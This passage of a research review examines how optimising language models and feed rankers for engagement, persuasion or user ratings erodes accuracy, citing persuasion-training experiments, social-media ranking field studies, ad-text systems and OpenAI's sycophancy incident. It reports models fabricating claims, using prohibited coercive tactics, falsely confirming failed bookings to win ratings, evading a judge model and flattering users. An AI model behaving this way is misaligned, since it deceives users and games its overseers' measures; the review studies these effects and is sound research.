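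The result depends on how the researchers wrote the simulated users. They chose settings in which they expected trouble, and describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to behave this way. That is plausible, but the experiment does not measure how many real people reward bad advice, or whether a chatbot could identify them from the information it normally has.

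The experiment also does not settle whether planning further ahead makes manipulation worse, as theory predicts. Most of the training covered one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### Instructions, filters and penalties

Telling a model to be honest did not prevent the problem. El and Zou instructed their models to stay faithful to their sources, and the Old Bailey prosecutors were told to be honest. Wei and colleagues also tried much more detailed guidance, which defined all 42 tactics and prohibited the 11 unacceptable ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of prohibited tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. In some cases, the model correctly listed the prohibited tactics in its written reasoning and then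 used them in its argument.

The researchers next generated practice trials, kept 614 that contained no prohibited tactics, and trained the models to imitate these demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from the more capable GPT-5.4-mini, prohibited tactics fell by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger one. But the improvement shrank quickly once the models began training on the juror's beliefs alone, because that reward favoured prohibited tactics.

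Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each type of prohibited tactic that appeared in a trial. Three types therefore reduced the reward by 0.9, as much as a prosecutor could gain from completely convincing a sceptical juror. The table shows the changes over 200 training steps, during which the models also had the detailed guidance.

| Training with the penalty | Model | Prohibited tactics per trial | Average gain in the juror's belief |
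|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Without demonstrations | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive, but much less so than without the penalty. Under the basic instructions, training on belief alone had increased the average gain by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. A company that competes on persuasion would therefore give up some persuasiveness by using the penalty.

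Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe. False and distorted claims were harder to remove, possibly because the penalty counted types of tactic, so six fabricated claims drew the same penalty as one. The same language model also played the juror, identified the prohibited tactics during training and measured the final result. If a prosecutor learned to phrase a false claim so that this model did not detect it, the measured improvement would be larger than the real one.

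After extra training to recognise fabrications, the models could identify invented claims almost perfectly, but they used about as many prohibited tactics in their arguments as before. A model that can identify a false claim can still make it if the reward favours the claim.

Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. They tested several versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steer customers away from booking at all. This also earned good ratings, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

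Mixing in examples from standard safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might have concluded that the chatbot was safe.

El and Zou ran into a different kind of safeguard when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, which rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Blocking a whole subject can prevent this training, but only for the subjects the company blocks and only on its own service.

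### A reward model tested on real people

Experiments with simulated audiences cannot establish whether the same trade-off occurs with people. The best evidence on people is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Across three studies with 76,977 participants, British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the participants' ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

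In the first study, the researchers logged changes in participants' beliefs, data that companies seldom have. They used 56,283 conversations from this log to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. In the later studies, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the best-of-many selection described earlier, applied to persuasion instead of clicks, and it left the chatbot itself unchanged.

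The researchers also tried a simpler method, training Meta's Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. An automated system with access to web search rated the accuracy of every factual claim, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The next table shows how each method changed persuasion and the share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

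| Method and models | Change in persuasion | Change in accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two Llama models (second study) | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Reward model, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (second study) | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| Reward model, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (third study) | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |
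| Imitation, two Llama models (second study) | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |

The reward model increased the Llama models' persuasive effect substantially relative to the roughly 7.3 points they achieved without it. It also made about one more claim in every 45 inaccurate. For the commercial models, the gain was small or absent, and neither fall in accuracy was statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models wrote more consistent replies, which gave the reward model less variation to choose from.

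Imitation raised accuracy, even though the models trained this way also learned from a record of what had persuaded people. Many of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models, so they probably copied some of its accuracy along with its style.

### Prompting had a larger effect on accuracy

An instruction that required no training reduced accuracy much more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective strategy was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which was 2.29 points more persuasive than only asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction called for high-quality facts, but the models' claims became less accurate. This table gives the share of claims rated accurate in each condition.

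| Model | Other strategies | Facts and evidence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second study) | 82.0% | 73.3% | −8.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (second study) | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third study) | 89.5% | 84.4% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (third study) | 78.3% | 62.1% | −16.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (third study) | 82.0% | 72.2% | −9.9 |
| Grok-3 (third study) | 73.2% | 44.9% | −28.4 |

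Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that methods which made AI more persuasive also systematically made it less accurate. This is a fair summary of their results overall, but the losses in accuracy had different causes. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy by 5 to 28 points. Selection by the reward model, which is the only one of the two methods that learns from a log of past outcomes, lowered it by about 2 points at most.

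The two effects may still share a mechanism. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the reward model led the Llama models to make about one more claim per conversation. If a model makes more claims than it can get right, training that rewards quantity will lower accuracy, even if it doesn't reward false claims.

The falsehoods did not seem to make conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across the whole experiment, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Similarly, invented numbers could explain only part of the gain for El and Zou's posts. In the Old Bailey trials, however, fabrication was associated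 with larger changes in belief, perhaps because the juror depended entirely on the prosecutor for its facts.

The reward model could also have done more harm if it had been able to choose a conversation's strategy. It chose only among replies that followed the same strategy, but a system without that limit would probably have settled on the fact-heavy strategy, which was both more persuasive and less accurate. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training that the researchers identified, conversations averaged 22.5 factual claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

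### Choices, beliefs and ratings compared with live engagement

None of these targets measures accuracy. When people choose between two messages, the model is rewarded for writing the more appealing one, so it can win more often even while inventing fewer numbers, as Llama did on social media. When the target is a change in belief, the reward is the same whether the belief becomes more accurate or less. Users base their ratings on what they know at the time, so a false booking confirmation can earn a thumbs-up.

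The size of the problem seems to depend less on the type of target than on whether the audience can check what it reads and how strongly the training optimizes for the target. The Old Bailey juror had no way to check anything, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought its belief close to certainty. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had their own knowledge of British politics, and the reward model only chose among a dozen or so replies that the chatbot might have sent anyway. These differences would explain why fabrications multiplied in the first experiment and accuracy fell by only about two points in the second. But the experiments also differ in their models, subjects and definitions of inaccuracy, so comparing their results cannot separate these explanations.

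None of the four experiments measured live engagement, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. All audience members had to read the messages and respond to them. On a real feed, a message first has to stop people from scrolling past, and the tactics that do this may differ from those that win an argument or a comparison with one other post. Readers of a feed can also argue in the comments, learn the truth elsewhere or stop using the service, which could reduce the reward for false claims.

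The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to natural conditions, because participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. They averaged seven exchanges over about nine minutes. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change in attitude. But participants had signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers leave open how many people would choose to have a long political conversation with a chatbot in everyday life.

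## Experiments and measurements on social media feeds

Researchers have studied the effects of engagement ranking outside the laboratory by recording people's feeds through browser extensions, hiding or reordering posts, and randomly assigning people to different rankings.

The results concern three outcomes that public debate often mixes up. *Exposure* is what a feed shows people, *belief* is what they think afterwards, and *supply* is what people choose to post. A ranking that doubled the number of angry posts in a feed would change exposure even if no reader changed their mind. It would change supply only if people noticed what was spreading and wrote angrier posts in response.

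Many of these studies compare a ranked feed with a *chronological* one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

### What ranking puts in front of people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement-ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

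| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers had GPT-4 rate the tweets instead.

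The last row matters most for a system that learns from engagement. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and its political tweets less. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and considered choices predicts this kind of gap between engagement and stated preference, although people may also overstate in surveys how much they want civil politics.

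Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by *stated preference*, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so in their set. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking.

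A small change to the method avoided much of this. Suppose someone wants to see seven of the tweets and is indifferent to eight others. The original method fills the last three places at random from those eight, while the modified one picks non-hostile ones first. The change greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates could get different results.

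### Replies to posts that people dislike

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) compared what X promotes with what its users say they value. In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model rated how strongly each post in their feeds expressed each value. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

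They summarised the match as a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. X made posts about security, tradition and obeying rules more prominent, and posts about caring and dependability less prominent.

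The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, so the ranking may not have conflicted with Republicans' values at all.

The researchers suspect that replies explain the pattern. Participants tended to like and repost things that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies were almost uncorrelated with their values, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who replies to argue with a post she dislikes could therefore cause the ranking to show her more posts like it, giving her more posts to argue with.

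This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these (about 65) were replies. They did not test the loop by experiment, but say someone should. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) overstates the data in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up most of the engagement and went mainly to posts that matched people's values.

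X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post on X. He confirmed that X had once favoured replies and called the model that predicts them the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said X had since raised the weight of that prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its earlier level. His statement supports the researchers' explanation, though outsiders have no other evidence for the size of the reduction. X also gave replies less weight than before in the ranking weights it published in August 2026, so the study describes a ranking that X has since changed.

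### More activists and less news

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and the chronological feeds of several hundred American users in the summer of 2023. Ranked posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for chronological ones. Posts by news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked feed. The ranked feed had larger shares of posts by political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%).

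The ranking also favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter had earlier run its own experiment on about two million users and found a similar tilt towards right-leaning politicians and news sources, but no evidence that the ranking favoured extreme groups.

Training on engagement may not have caused all of these differences. A ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, and its owner can promote or demote whatever they like. Comparing it with a chronological feed measures the effect of the whole system, and the model trained on an outcome log is only one part of that system.

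### The cost of hiding toxic posts

Removing hostile content is a more direct way to test whether it increases engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, using a browser extension that 742 people installed. The paper is forthcoming in the American Economic Review, and the figures below come from its January 2025 draft.

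The extension secretly hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. A model predicted what share of people would call each text toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the group would have seen.

Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that combined time spent, posts, reactions, clicks on advertisements and similar measures. The changes were larger on some platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, mainly other social media. If only one platform removes toxic posts, it may therefore lose some of its audience to platforms that do not.

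Hiding 7% of a feed might reduce engagement because there is less to read. To check this, the researchers ran a separate survey in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. People also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones, but posts that merely contained swearing had no such effect. Hateful posts may therefore increase curiosity while reducing enjoyment, and an outcome log would record only the curiosity.

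Kalra (2025) removed personalisation altogether and measured a much larger loss. In an experiment with eight million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, one group received randomly chosen posts instead of ranked ones. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%, so part of the drop in exposure may reflect people watching less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. Ranking can increase exposure to such posts, but some users evidently want them and will share them even when the feed is random.

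### Null results from the 2020 election

Changing a feed does not necessarily change what its readers believe. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the main results. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw fewer uncivil posts, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

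In a companion experiment, the same team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This did not reduce polarisation either, and it left people knowing less about politics. Reshares, which critics often blame for spreading falsehood, also carried news that people would otherwise have missed.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. Participants saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their answers did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes, including belief in false claims.

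After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes systematically reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. They objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for the changes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of the posts in the ranked feed and 4% of those in the chronological feed, and that emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%. An experiment run then would find less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, although the opposite is usually true. The null result on attitudes would also partly reflect an unusually cautious version of the ranking.

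Guess and colleagues defended their work in a published reply. Facebook had announced the changes at the time. But according to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, told the editor of Science that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Facebook's usual ranking changes beliefs, and their criticism leaves open whether users see more or less misinformation under that ranking than they would in a chronological feed.

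### Later experiments that found effects

Two experiments on X changed people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, participants who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party and those who saw fewer felt warmer, by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. There was no detectable difference between the parties.

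Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 people to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They took account of which feed each person had used before, so they could test the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off separately.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. The shift appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Among people who had used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed made no significant difference to their opinions. This second group was about three times as large as the first, so the null result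 is not explained by having too few participants.

The accounts that people follow may explain it. Those who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, the system had changed the choices it would later observe. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use keeps the list of accounts it helped them build.

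| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on | 7 weeks | More conservative on policy and news, no change in polarisation |
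| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | 10 days | More than 2 points out of 100 towards or away from the other party |

In the table, the type of change seems to matter more than its length, because the shortest experiment had an effect and the longest did not. Neither experiment that turned off a ranking found an effect. Piccardi and colleagues changed the kind of post most likely to affect the feelings they measured, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things, some of which may cancel out. In the Facebook experiment, for instance, people saw less incivility but more politics. A ten-day study cannot show whether the effect lasts.

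The platforms differ as well. Nyhan and colleagues found that political information and news were only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw, whereas about half of the ranked posts in Gauthier and colleagues' data from X were political, so X's ranking has more political content to reorder. Gauthier and colleagues also note that their results depend on the preferences of X's owner and on the period they studied.

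The explanation based on followed accounts is uncertain because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves, and such people may respond to a ranking differently from those who accept the default. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they cannot rule out differences in personality. Their findings also don't bear on accuracy, because caring more about immigration or thinking less of the Ukrainian president is a change of opinion, which cannot be marked true or false.

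### How often these studies measured accuracy

In the best-known study of truth on social media, Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) found that false news on Twitter travelled farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news in every category, and that the difference was greatest for political news. Their data went back to 2006, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, so the study mostly shows what people chose to share rather than what a ranking promoted.

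In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander re-examined part of that result. A *cascade* is a post together with all the reposts that descend from it. Larger cascades tend to be deeper because more reposts create more chances for a long chain to form. When Juul and Ugander compared only cascades of equal size, the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared. False news therefore does not seem to spread through a special kind of network path. False stories still reached more people, as they would if each reader were a little more likely to pass them on. Among these stories, engagement and accuracy were negatively correlated, so a ranker trained on reposts would tend to favour the false ones.

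False stories can be shared at a high rate even when overall exposure to them is low. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets from around the 2017 French presidential election. The average false story was shared 27 times and the average correction 7 times, but shares of false stories made up about one tweet in 12,000. The researchers relied on a newspaper's list of false stories and may have missed many others.

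Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who are strongly motivated to seek it out. They consider it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure. Their review seriously challenges any claim that engagement ranking misleads the average user. It is less reassuring about the fringe, because an average across all users is weak evidence about a system that treats each one differently. Williams and colleagues' chatbot misled only 2% of its simulated users, so it would also have looked harmless on average.

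Most of the field studies did not check whether posts were true, so few can show how feeds affect the accuracy of what people see. Milli and colleagues measured anger, partisanship and hostility, Epstein and colleagues measured values, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured toxicity, Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings, and Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions. None of these can stand in for a measure of accuracy, since an angry post, for example, may be accurate. Even the Facebook finding about untrustworthy content was based on judgments of sources rather than individual claims, an approach that misses errors by reliable outlets and counts many accurate reports from unreliable ones as untrustworthy.

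Experiments that measured belief directly had mixed results. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content and found no change in belief in false claims. When Guess and colleagues removed reshares, political knowledge fell. An experiment led by William Brady on the social network Bluesky found a loss of accuracy. According to Northwestern University (2026), his team compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological feed and a more diverse one in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content.

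People who used it were also worse at judging the platform's social norms, meaning what other users commonly think and do, and they overestimated the hostility between the parties, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. This is the clearest evidence from a real feed that engagement ranking can make a belief less accurate. But the belief was about other people, and a feed full of outraged posts misleads readers about other people even if every post in it is true. The experiment does not show that readers became worse at judging claims about vaccines or crime.

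### What people learn to post

All of these experiments change the feeds of individual readers, so they measure what ranking does with a given supply of posts and cannot detect whether ranking has changed that supply over the years. Suppose a politician has 100,000 followers and researchers move 50 of them to a chronological feed. Her other followers still see her most engaging posts first, so she has the same reasons as before to write the way she does. The 50 participants see the same posts in a different order.

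Milli and colleagues note that their own comparison could understate the ranking's full effect. If people on Twitter had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded such tweets, the chronological feed would contain them too, which would shrink the measured difference between the feeds.

There is good evidence that people who post on social media learn from the response. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and retweets for outrage were more likely to express it again. The same happened in two experiments on simulated versions of Twitter, with 240 participants in total, so the pattern is unlikely to arise only because people prone to outrage attract outraged followers.

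These users learned informally from the likes they received, much as a system learns when it trains on an outcome log. A feed ranker adds a second learner to the process, because it determines how many people see each post and so how many likes the author can receive. However, Brady and colleagues studied the effect of likes, which people also receive on a chronological feed. They did not measure how much of the learning would disappear without ranking.

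In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is already common, users paid less attention to feedback when deciding whether to express outrage, Yale Alumni Magazine reports. Likes may therefore increase outrage more among moderate users than among the most extreme ones.

In the experiment that hid toxic posts, the toxicity of participants' own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension did not change what they wrote. Participants seem to have copied the tone of what they read, without needing likes to encourage them. If so, a ranking that promotes hostile posts can lead users to write more hostile posts themselves, even when their own posts get no response.

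*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November (Clementson, 2026), applies this reasoning to false information. It describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages reach more people, the people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, the mixed results on persuasion do not settle how much harm ranking does, because a feed could leave its readers' attitudes unchanged for three months while slowly changing what there is to read.

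Clementson is right that the null results leave this possibility open, since the experiments could not have detected such an effect, but the claim that it exists still needs evidence. For outrage, there is some evidence for the first two steps, because Twitter's ranking promoted angry tweets and users who received likes for outrage produced more of it. For falsehood, the same chain is largely untested. False posts would have to gain more reach under engagement ranking, and the people who post them would have to notice and respond by posting more falsehoods. If Budak and colleagues are right about the audience for false content, some of the people who post it may also be committed enough to do so whatever the response.

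To test the idea, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, so that authors' audiences change along with readers' feeds. Companies sometimes change a ranking for everyone, as Facebook did in 2018 and X did in 2026, but this leaves no comparison group. A platform could instead introduce a change in some countries or language communities several months before it does so in others, and count how many new false claims people post in each one.

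## Company reports on systems tuned with clicks, ratings and watch time

Unlike outside researchers, a company can train a system on a new target, give it to thousands or millions of people, and compare them with a control group. Some companies have published such comparisons, and journalists have learned of others from leaked documents and interviews with staff. The companies' own employees wrote most of the published reports and chose what to measure.

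### Meta's ad-text model

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests rewritten versions of an advertisement's text, and they can run up to five. Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a language model trained to imitate examples of good rewriting. Jiang and colleagues then trained a version called AdLlama on clicks.

The researchers' log came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advertisement and let Facebook test them. Because each advertisement's texts shared the same image, title and targeting criteria, the researchers could pair two texts and mark the one with the higher click rate as better. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and built about 7 million pairs.

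A reward model learned from these pairs to give the better text a higher score. On new pairs it picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the clicks probably explains part of this low accuracy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will show the higher rate only about 64% of the time. Divergent delivery may also have given the two texts in a pair different audiences, but Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the wording alone.

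Reinforcement learning came next. The model rewrote advertisements, and training adjusted it to increase this quantity:

score from the reward model − β × divergence − α × length

Divergence measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the imitation model it started as. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long text.

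Despite the penalties, after a certain number of training steps the score kept rising but the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers chose a version from before that point using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. Over the ten weeks, AdLlama raised click-through from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but no more advertisements. Both groups had an AI tool, so the trial measures only the added effect of training on clicks.

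Neither the main text nor the appendix reports whether the advertisements became more or less accurate. The closest evidence is in the appendix, which reports that machine-written training examples for the imitation model contained more invented material than human-written ones. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, but a shop has less reason to reject a flattering exaggeration than a wrong price.

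The researchers do not report whether purchases, for which clicks are a proxy, also rose. AdLlama was trained only once, on advertisements that people had written, so the trial cannot show what would happen if the model were trained again on a log of its own advertisements.

### Later ad systems at Alibaba and Baidu

Chen and colleagues at Alibaba found that noisy click data could keep a title generator from learning to write titles that outperform human ones. They first trained the generator on 50,000 pairs, each consisting of a human-written title and a machine-written one that had drawn a higher click rate in a live test. In testing, the trained generator's titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Most items had received few page views, so many of the machine-written titles in the training pairs had probably won by chance.

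The researchers then ran each test in two identical groups. If the same title won in both, the pair counted fully in training; otherwise it counted half. They also found a better way to produce varied titles. The resulting system, in use since late 2024, raised click-through by 1.11% relative to human-written titles. If 3% of people clicked before, that is about one extra click per 3,000 views.

The Chinese search company Baidu rewarded an ad-text model for correctness as well as sales. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the model trained with different rewards. The commercial target was the share of views that lead to a click and then to a conversion, such as a purchase. The "semantic quality" score combines factual correctness, relevance to the product and avoidance of exaggerated or otherwise risky claims.

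| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| All of these, with some penalties aimed at individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

When the researchers rewarded conversions, the predicted conversion rate more than tripled and the quality score fell by a quarter. Rewarding quality as well restored the score but lowered the predicted conversion rate from 0.320% to 0.184%. Both changes fit the theory of partial targets.

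The combined score does not show how much of the drop came from factual errors rather than irrelevant text. The comparison also uses the same measures that Baidu used as rewards, and a model can learn to satisfy those measures without improving much.

In live use, the full system got 9.19% more conversions per view than an older production model. A model trained only by imitation got 5.25% more, so reinforcement learning accounted for less than half of the gain. The share of texts that passed Baidu's compliance screening rose from 73% for the oldest model to 94% for the full system. These results suggest that a company can improve conversions and compliance together if it rewards both in training, although a text that passes a screen for advertising rules may still be inaccurate.

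### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. OpenAI said that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company scores replies with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

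The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

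The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination and deception, block a launch even when live tests look good. Until then, it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress, and they had not directly blocked releases.

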